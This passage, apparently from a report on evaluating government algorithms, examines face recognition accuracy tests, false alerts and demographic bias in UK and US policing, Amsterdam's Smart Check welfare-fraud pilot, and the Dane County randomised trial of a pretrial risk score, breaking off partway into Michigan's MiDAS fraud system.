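Governments probably test face recognition more thoroughly than any other opaque system they use. The testers seldom see how the software works, but they can easily get the correct answers. A laboratory that photographs a volunteer twice knows that both pictures show the same person, whereas a benefits office has to pay an investigator to find out whether a claim is fraudulent. The laboratory can therefore run huge numbers of comparisons and count the errors. It has much more difficulty reproducing the conditions of a busy street or the way an officer decides what to do about a match.

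### Scores, thresholds and watchlists

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar two faces are. In *one-to-one matching*, it makes a single comparison, such as between a traveller at an airport gate and their passport photograph. In *one-to-many matching*, it compares one face with every image in a collection. Police do this live, by comparing passers-by with a watchlist of people they are looking for, and retrospectively, by comparing an image, such as one from a security camera, with stored photographs of people they have arrested.

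The software declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold. As with the fraud tool, a higher threshold means fewer false positives and more misses. A score is meaningful only within one product. In an example from slides by NIST's Grother, 0.41 from one company's algorithm is a strong match, while 2,521 from another's is a failed one.

The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as a match. The *false alert rate* is more useful for a watchlist. It is the share of passers-by not on the list whom the system matches to someone who is. If the false match rate is f and the list holds N images, the false alert rate is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, assuming independent comparisons. This is close to N × f when the result is small.

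A false match rate of one in a million is excellent at a passport gate. In a live system that compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 images, the same rate would produce false alerts for about 1% of people, or 1,000 in a crowd of 100,000. Live systems therefore need a much stricter threshold than passport gates.

### NIST's tests of sealed algorithms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing public evaluation of face recognition. NIST's 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* explains that vendors submit compiled programs, which NIST runs without learning how they work. Because NIST runs the tests itself and withholds the test photographs, vendors cannot train their software on those images or leave out bad results. They could do both in the vendor-run tests that OMB's memo allows US agencies to rely on.

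The best algorithms are now very accurate on good photographs, and even average ones do well. NIST's one-to-one evaluation included more than 350 algorithms in March 2026. One from Iris ID, which ranked 112th on border photographs, missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

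In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's one-to-many evaluation. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), these included first place in searches of police photographs of 12 million people and over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million people would return about 12 wrong people.

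NIST published its first large study of face recognition accuracy by sex, age and race or country of birth in 2019. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that, for its current figures, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then measures how often the algorithm confuses two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. If one group has ten times as many false matches as another at the same threshold, an agency that uses that threshold can expect a similar gap. Better cameras would not remove the gap, because false matches mostly come from real similarities between faces and occur even in pristine images.

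NIST does not certify products. The entries it described in 2019 were prototypes from company laboratories, so the version an agency buys could behave differently. Agencies may also keep old versions for years. In 2025 Britain's national police database still ran software that the German company Cognitec had released in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that several updates had followed.

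### Volunteers on Oxford Street

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, ran a test closer to real police work for the Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police. In summer 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly film extras and police cadets, walked past police cameras during five live deployments in London and Cardiff (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). NPL later replayed the video through NeoFace, software made by the Japanese company NEC and used by both forces.

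About 132,000 members of the public also passed the cameras. The laboratory counted only the volunteers' matches because it didn't know who the other people were. To measure hits, it put the volunteers' own photographs on the watchlist. To measure false alerts, it removed those photographs and used about 178,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from the Asian, Black and White groups. Each measurement used about 4,000 passes. The watchlist was far larger than any that police had used, which made errors frequent enough to count.

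| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts with 178,000 images | Expected false alert rate with 10,000 images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | Below 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Below 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | About 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | About 1 in 1,500 |

The last column comes from dividing by 17.8, the ratio between the two watchlist sizes. At the default threshold of 0.60, the laboratory also tried settings that accepted poorer face images. Recognition rose to 89% and false alerts to 0.30%, which gives the headline rate of 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000. The laboratory chose these settings after seeing its first results and tested them on the same footage, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere.

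The headline rate is based on only 12 false alerts. Chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 11,500, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 12 alerts came from seven people. The result of zero false alerts at 0.64 has the same weakness. By the 3/n rule, 4,000 passes without a false alert would support a rate below roughly 1 in 24,000 for the smaller watchlist if the passes were independent. But the same volunteers walked past about ten times each. If a given face either always or never causes a false alert, the test had only 405 independent cases, and the bound is about 1 in 2,400.

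The results by ethnicity depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.56, false alerts affected 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White volunteers, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. At 0.60 with the adjusted settings, false alerts affected 4 Asian, 3 Black and no White volunteers. The laboratory called the system "equitable" at that threshold because the difference was not statistically significant.

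That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because seven people are too few to show that the rates are equal. If every volunteer had been equally likely to cause a false alert, the chance of finding no White person among the seven would have been about 2%. This calculation tests a pattern noticed only after the results were in, so it somewhat overstates the evidence against equal rates, but it hardly suggests that the rates are equal. A separate estimate, from still photographs and a watchlist resembling the Met's, also suggests that they differ. At a threshold of 0.60, it gives about 1 false alert in 4,300 for Black men and 1 in 4,600 for Asian men, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 for White men and women.

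Big Brother Watch (2023), a group that campaigns against live facial recognition, objected that the system was biased and that the remedy depended on police choosing the right settings. Mansfield did recommend a threshold of 0.60 or higher "where operationally possible", which left the choice to the police.

### What 1 in 6,000 means in a crowd

Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras and the watchlist holds 10,000 images. At a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000, the police should expect about 17 false alerts. If 20 people on the list are in the crowd, the system will also find about 18 of them, so roughly half of its alerts will be right. If nobody on the list is there, all of its alerts will be wrong.

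With a watchlist of 1,000, the expected number of false alerts falls to about 1.7. Doubling the original list of 10,000 to 20,000 would raise it to about 34, and keeping the original list but lowering the threshold to 0.56 would raise it to about 65. A force can therefore substantially reduce false alerts by leaving off the list people it has no particular reason to expect.

Image quality affects both kinds of error. In the NPL test, the system recognised 91% of volunteers in lighter crowds and 85% in denser ones. On the most crowded day it recognised only 77% of people shorter than 170 cm, probably because others blocked the camera's view of them. Accepting blurred or angled faces lets the system find more people, but such faces are more likely to match the wrong person. In earlier deployments, poor watchlist photographs also tended to cause false alerts.

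The test conditions were favourable in some ways. All five days were sunny, and the volunteers' watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, whereas those on a real watchlist may be years old. But compressing the saved video may have made recognition slightly worse than it would have been live.

The laboratory has reused these images to test other companies' products, most recently Corsight's live system (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing them makes the products easier to compare, but anything unusual about those 400 or so people and five sunny days carries over to each new test.

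### The Police National Database

British police forces share a database of about 19 million custody photographs and run about 25,000 retrospective searches on it a month. The 2023 study also tested NEC's software on retrospective searches, and the software ranked the right person first every time. A police web page, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reports this as "no demographic performance variation". But the test applied no threshold, so a search for someone missing from the collection would always return a list of wrong people. The hit rate does not measure which groups appear on such lists.

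The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined false positives from the Cognitec software that the national database uses. The test included 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in a collection of about 180,000, and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs were not.

| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
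|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches with a picture of a Black woman who was not in the collection returned someone else 9.9% of the time. The figure was 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but results still differed by race, as the software found 98% of Asian volunteers and only 87% of Black volunteers.

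False positives mainly harm people whose photographs are in the database, since they may become suspects. To see who would be affected, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the sex and ethnicity of people police arrest. White men account for 69% of those arrests but, at a threshold of 0.70, made up only 29% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list. Asian men account for 7% of arrests but made up 27% of these errors.

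The police have refused to reveal which threshold they use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a hit rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, which suggests that the police use a threshold in that range. The Home Office described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances apparently include the setting that police use.

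The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection. If false matches grew in proportion, the 0.2% rate at 0.85 would become roughly one wrong candidate in five searches. This estimate is rough because the real database has a different mix of people and the pictures police submit are often worse.

### Why police lowered the threshold again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

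At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with possible matches to 3,500. The laboratory results gave no reason to expect such a large loss of useful leads. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, removed more than nine-tenths of the false positives and lowered the hit rate by less than two percentage points. One explanation is that security camera pictures are so poor that many correct matches score below the higher threshold. Another is that most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person. The forces' complaint is a good argument only if the first explanation is right, and the percentages alone cannot settle that. Police could find out by taking a sample of old cases in which they later established the suspect's identity and rerunning the original pictures at both thresholds.

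Scottish figures show how much ordinary police searches differ from laboratory tests. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate of 2% partly to custody photographs too poor to use. Many of the people in the other 98% of searches may never have been in the database, so the match rate does not show how often the software missed someone who was.

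The Home Office responded to the criticism by saying that trained operators and investigating officers check every possible match. It also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police reissued their training and guidance. The ICO, which regulates how police handle personal data, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

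In December 2025 the Home Office said the new algorithm could run "at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it was making a much stronger claim, calling the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Forces can start using the algorithm in 2027. The government also plans to require independent bias testing and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. Under those plans, someone would still need to check which threshold a force uses after the test.

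### False alerts in real deployments

The Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, as Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* recounts. The force invited Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex to observe. Their 2019 report on six of the trials found that only 8 of 42 matches were verifiably correct. The Met called the report negative and unbalanced, and preferred a figure of about one false alert per 1,000 faces. Both figures can be right, because the police measured errors as a share of everyone who walked past, while the researchers measured them as a share of the people the system flagged.

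Recent deployments have produced far fewer false alerts. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces on London's railways in a 2026 trial and had one false match. *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) covers the first three months of the trial in Western Australia, where police are also using NEC software. *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face recognition, later put the count there at nine wrong alerts in 1.38 million faces, or about 1 in 153,000.

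These rates are much better than 1 in 6,000. The software may have improved, but shorter watchlists and higher thresholds could explain much of the difference. By the rule for one failure, a single false match in 500,000 is also compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 105,000. Officers in the trials probably detected most of the false alerts they acted on, because they could ask for identification. They could not count the wanted people who walked past without an alert, which is why NPL needed volunteers.

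A system that almost never raises an alert will have a very low false alert rate. The London rail trial cost £320,000, and face recognition did not lead directly to any arrests during it. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, according to the Home Office. Neither result shows how many wanted people the cameras missed.

Some agencies now write accuracy requirements into their own rules. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the UK's immigration enforcement service did so for live facial recognition in October 2026. Such a requirement is easier to enforce if it covers misses as well as false alerts and states the watchlist size.

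### From a wrong match to a wrongful arrest

NPL's tests did not include officers' decisions. They therefore provide no evidence for or against the Home Office's main defence of the national database, which is that people check the matches.

The police inspectorate examined that safeguard in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was a lead, not evidence. Some acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

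As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. In a statement by the APCC (2025), the elected commissioners who oversee the police said they also knew of no individual case of harm, but thought this was "more by luck than design". The solicitor Iain Gould disputes that there was no harm. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) describes how police arrested his client after a face recognition match. Live recognition can also lead to a wrongful stop. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says police held him for 30 minutes after a false alert, until he proved his identity.

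Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* summarises an investigation that found eight known wrongful arrests in the United States. Police had failed to check alibis and, in one case, ignored that the woman they arrested was visibly pregnant. Of 23 police departments with detailed records, 15 had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. Another 17 kept records too vague to show whether officers had looked for any. Eight is therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches led to arrests.

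A wrong match can also make later checks less reliable. The software picks the most similar face out of thousands or millions, so an innocent candidate will often look like the suspect. If an officer then compares the two photographs, or shows the candidate's picture to a witness, the resemblance adds little independent evidence. An alibi or a phone record would be a much better check because it doesn't depend on the person's appearance.

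### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government records for their faces. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it in May 2025. In the AI inventory that their parent department, Homeland Security, published in January 2026, both agencies listed the app as high-impact and already deployed, and named NEC as the vendor. ICE had not finished its impact assessment and was still developing its monitoring, while CBP said its monitoring was sufficient. OMB's deadline for documenting the minimum practices was about two months away.

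NPL's 2023 study included a test of a similar use, with NEC's software and 1,143 photographs that staff had taken on a phone. The software ranked the correct person first every time, but everyone photographed was in the collection. For an immigration stop, what happens when the person is not in the collection matters just as much. Apart from a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people in that test was 0.653. A threshold of 0.66 would therefore have prevented every false match except between the twins, but it would also have rejected five correct matches, mostly because of reflections in people's glasses. In a much larger collection, some strangers would probably score higher.

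Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and said it uses a deliberately high threshold and searches only limited CBP immigration records. The department did not state the threshold or an error rate, so outsiders can't compare the app with the NPL results. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported court testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same woman in Oregon, at least one of which must have been wrong.

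How much such an error matters depends on what officers may do with a match. According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, ICE officials said that they treat a match as "definitive" and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. If Thompson's account is accurate, a citizen whom the app misidentifies might be unable to correct the error even with a birth certificate. Under British police guidance, a match is only a lead.

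## Pilots and field trials

A field trial runs a system on real cases, with the staff who would use it. They have to act on its output, which no police officer had to do in the National Physical Laboratory's tests. A trial can also compare the results with those of the existing process, so it is the best source of evidence on whether people do better with the system than without it.

### Silent runs, limited pilots and randomised trials

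Suppose the benefits office wants to try out its fraud tool. The safest way is a silent run, in which the tool scores every incoming claim but caseworkers decide as usual without seeing the scores. Investigators then check a sample of the claims, including those the tool would have flagged, and the office compares the tool's choices with the caseworkers'. Nobody loses a payment if the tool is wrong. But a silent run can't show what caseworkers would do with the flags. They might ignore them, or stop reading the claims the tool had passed.

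In a limited pilot, staff use the tool for real decisions, perhaps in one office or for a few months. The office can see how staff react, but it has to compare the pilot with earlier months or other offices, which may differ for unrelated reasons. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* gives an example from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which introduced a risk score for arrested people as part of wider reforms. Most of the changes came at a stage before staff had completed the score report, so the score itself can't have caused them.

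A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which claims staff handle with the tool. With enough claims, the two groups will be alike in everything else, so any difference in results too large to be luck must come from the tool. This works even where the law requires a person to decide, because staff still make every decision and the office randomises only whether they get the tool's advice.

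### A fraud model designed to be fair

A caseworker checks each welfare application in Amsterdam for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

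*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still comparatively rare. Smart Check is an exception because the city gave the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners several versions of the model. The city could not hand over applicants' records under data protection law, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

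Smart Check was much less opaque than most systems of this kind. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that shows staff how much each input added to an applicant's score. It used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postal codes, because these can indirectly reveal ethnic origin.

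They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that the model could learn the investigators' biases from these cases. The cases were also unrepresentative. Investigators had judged more than half of them worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

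| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The choice is defensible, but it meant the city could pass its own fairness test while failing others.

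### Bias found and corrected before launch

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts then re-examined those it flagged. This was in effect a silent run, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

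The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city would have known that the model was biased but not whether it was worse than the staff it was meant to replace.

The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality, and less to people with a non-Western one, among past cases that had merited investigation. They did the reverse among cases that had not. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The developers did not try to correct other disparities. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that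 gap.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was "disproportionate". According to the City of Amsterdam, the council also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

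Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought no technical correction would be enough. In his view, equal treatment by nationality would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, for example, and there would always be smaller groups that nobody had checked. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, saw the corrected results as a reason to go ahead.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

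The pilot ran for a few months between April and August 2023 (accounts differ slightly on the dates) and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, describes three human checks. One employee decided whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions meant to keep them from trusting the model too much.

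The journalists found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, though it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at identifying applications that merited investigation. Bias also returned, in the opposite direction from before. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The city gives a different account. It says its final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It calls the results on bias inconclusive.

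The accounts also conflict on how the city made the comparison. Pulitzer Center writes that a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same period to compare it with. Both could be partly right if staff checked the applications after the model had labelled them, but staff who had already seen the labels would not provide an independent comparison.

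The city's caution about the bias results is reasonable, because in a pilot of 1,600 applicants the 22% figure alone is not enough to judge whether the new bias was real. Suppose half of the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, or 80. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men instead, the same relative gap would appear by chance only about 4% of the time.

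Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many cases because the threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low. That would fit a model trained on files in which more than half of the cases merited investigation. Raising the threshold could have fixed the excess. Lighthouse Reports has no comparably simple explanation for why the bias changed direction.

De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve the model. In November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had sufficiently shown that the city needed it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

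Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. No pilot of 1,600 people could have met Groot Wassink's standard of certainty, which the caseworkers did not have to meet.

The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The entry still says that the model's advantages include treating groups more equally and judging applications better than staff do.

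### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, arrested people soon appear before a court commissioner, whom most of the research papers call a judge. The commissioner either releases them on a signed promise to return, known as a signature bond, or requires cash bail. The county wanted to know whether a risk score would improve these decisions.

The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and about eight facts about their criminal history and charges. It rates the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the commissioner can ignore.

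In the trial described by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the commissioner a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the last digit was even. Nobody else knew the numbers in advance, so prosecutors could not influence which cases got a printout. Staff assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

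The interim analysis covered 1,891 people from the first year, 948 with the printout and 943 without. The commissioner released 705 people in each group on a signature bond. About 30% of people in the printout group later missed a court date and 27% had a new crime recorded, compared with 29% and 28% in the group without it. The analysis found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but no clear effect on racial differences.

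These totals could hide better decisions about individuals. They are hard to detect, because if the commissioner requires bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how randomisation gets around this. The commissioner can make two mistakes:

- releasing someone who goes on to offend, which researchers can count
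- requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, which they cannot

Because the groups are alike, about the same share of each would have behaved well on a signature bond. Each time the commissioner releases one more of these people, one fewer is given bail needlessly. So researchers can calculate the difference in total errors between the groups from data on the people released, even though they don't know either group's total.

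With the printout, the commissioner released 503 people with no new crime recorded and 202 with at least one. Without it, the figures were 494 and 211. The error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with the printout, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, likewise found no significant improvement.

The study also estimated how the score would have done alone. Its errors are only partly observable, because it sometimes recommends release for people from whom the commissioner required bail, but the best and worst results compatible with the data can be calculated. For missed court dates and violent crime, the score alone did significantly worse than the commissioner did with or without the printout. In particular, it tended to recommend bail for people who would not have offended.

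*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) reported the final results. The score changed decisions somewhat. Among people rated 5 for risk of new crime, for example, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% with the printout and 58% without it. But the study found no significant change in new crimes (28% of cases with the score and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

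Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons, though they are certain of neither. First, people with high scores missed court dates only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the score did not separate them well by risk. Second, bail seemed to prevent misconduct in only about 5% of people, which no laboratory test of the score's accuracy could have revealed. If that is right, even a far more accurate score would have made little difference, because the bail decision hardly affected how people behaved.

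A similar trial in Utah shows how much such results depend on the place. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges used the same score but decided from paper files without a hearing. The Utah judges were much harsher than the recommendations, whereas in Dane County the recommendations were usually harsher than the commissioner's decisions. Seeing the score raised the share of people the Utah judges released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%. The more heavily one weighs needless bail against new crimes, the more this looks like an improvement.

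### Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

The Dane County data also bear on the common assumption that a human reviewer will correct a flawed system. When the printout recommended bail, the commissioner still released the person on a signature bond in 162 of 335 cases (48%). The commissioner made fewer errors with the score than the score would have made alone, so this review probably prevented some needless bail.

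That is a reason not to let the score decide by itself, but it doesn't justify giving the score to the commissioner, who did about as well without it. An agency that only compares the system with and without human review could credit the review with a success and miss that the system adds nothing.

Other reviewers may make outcomes worse by overriding a tool's recommendations. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations*, studied pretrial hearings in Pittsburgh from 2017 to 2019. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so judges who often followed a risk tool and judges who seldom did saw similar defendants. They conclude that if the judges who seldom followed the tool had done so more often, more people could have been released before trial and racial disparities would have shrunk, with no effect on public safety.

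Neither study planted errors in the advice to see how many a reviewer would notice, which would be the most direct test. A benefits office could do this with old claims whose correct outcome it knows. It would mix, say, 300 wrong flags with correct ones and count how many of each its caseworkers dismissed. It would need both counts because a caseworker who dismissed every flag would catch all the errors but also dismiss all the correct flags.

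In the earlier example, the fraud tool flagged 4,950 honest claimants and 900 fraudulent ones. If caseworkers reviewed these flags and dismissed 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones, 990 honest people would still be under suspicion and 180 fraudulent claimants would be cleared. More than half of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

The US, EU and Canadian rules on human oversight do not require agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, so an agency can comply without knowing whether the figure is 80% or 8%. A rule that counts human review as a safeguard should require the agency to test the reviewers together with the system, on cases like those they will handle. The test should include cases that the system passes, since a reviewer who sees only flagged cases will never see a fraud that the system missed.

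### Scale, time and the people in the trial

Even a fairly large trial contains few serious failures. Of the 1,891 people in the interim Dane County data, 109 had a new violent crime recorded, 60 with the score and 49 without. The score's true effect on the share of people with a new violent crime could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 3, and a rise of 3 points would increase that share by more than half. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%. An error as rare as one in 50,000 would almost certainly not appear in either trial (see the section on statistical theory).

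Amsterdam would have had trouble measuring even ordinary performance. If it had randomly assigned half of its 1,600 applications to the model and half to caseworkers, the caseworkers would have flagged about 56 at their usual rate of 7%. If the model had flagged as many and 55% of those flags had been correct instead of 45%, the difference could easily have been luck.

Longer trials help, but agencies may not wait for the results. Dane County's final report arrived more than six years after the trial began. The county started printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), four years before it learned that the score had made no measurable difference. If a vendor's product changes several times a year, a six-year trial would mostly evaluate versions no longer in use.

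People may also behave differently during a trial. Amsterdam's staff knew that the city was evaluating the model and may have checked its flags more carefully than they would after years of routine use. In Dane County, a commissioner who saw the score in half of the cases could have learned what raised it and applied that knowledge to the other half, making the measured effect too small. Randomising by judge or by office would prevent this, but it requires many of them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates additional judges to study how such effects could distort the result, noting that the original Dane County analysis covers only one judge.

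A live trial also uses an unproven system on people who may have little choice about it. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam could hardly apply elsewhere, and a wrong flag could lead to an investigation. Under the US exemption for pilots, agencies are expected to let people opt in or out only when possible. A silent run should therefore come first, as it did in Amsterdam, where it revealed the bias against non-Dutch applicants before the model affected anyone. For the live stage, the agency can delay penalties until someone has independently checked each flag, and decide in advance how many wrongful investigations would end the trial.

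## Studies of systems already in use

Many agencies put a system into use without a trial like those in Amsterdam and Dane County, and outsiders examine it only after it has affected people. By then it has handled thousands of cases, so faults that a pilot of 1,600 people might miss can become obvious. But journalists, lawyers and researchers mostly investigate systems that somebody has complained about, so the four cases here show how systems fail in use but can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

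### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state introduced in 2013, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. According to a University of Michigan explainer (2024), unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The agency had a strong incentive to recover money it had paid out wrongly.

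A federal appeals court described the process in a 2019 ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, so the person seemed to have income in weeks they had not worked. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

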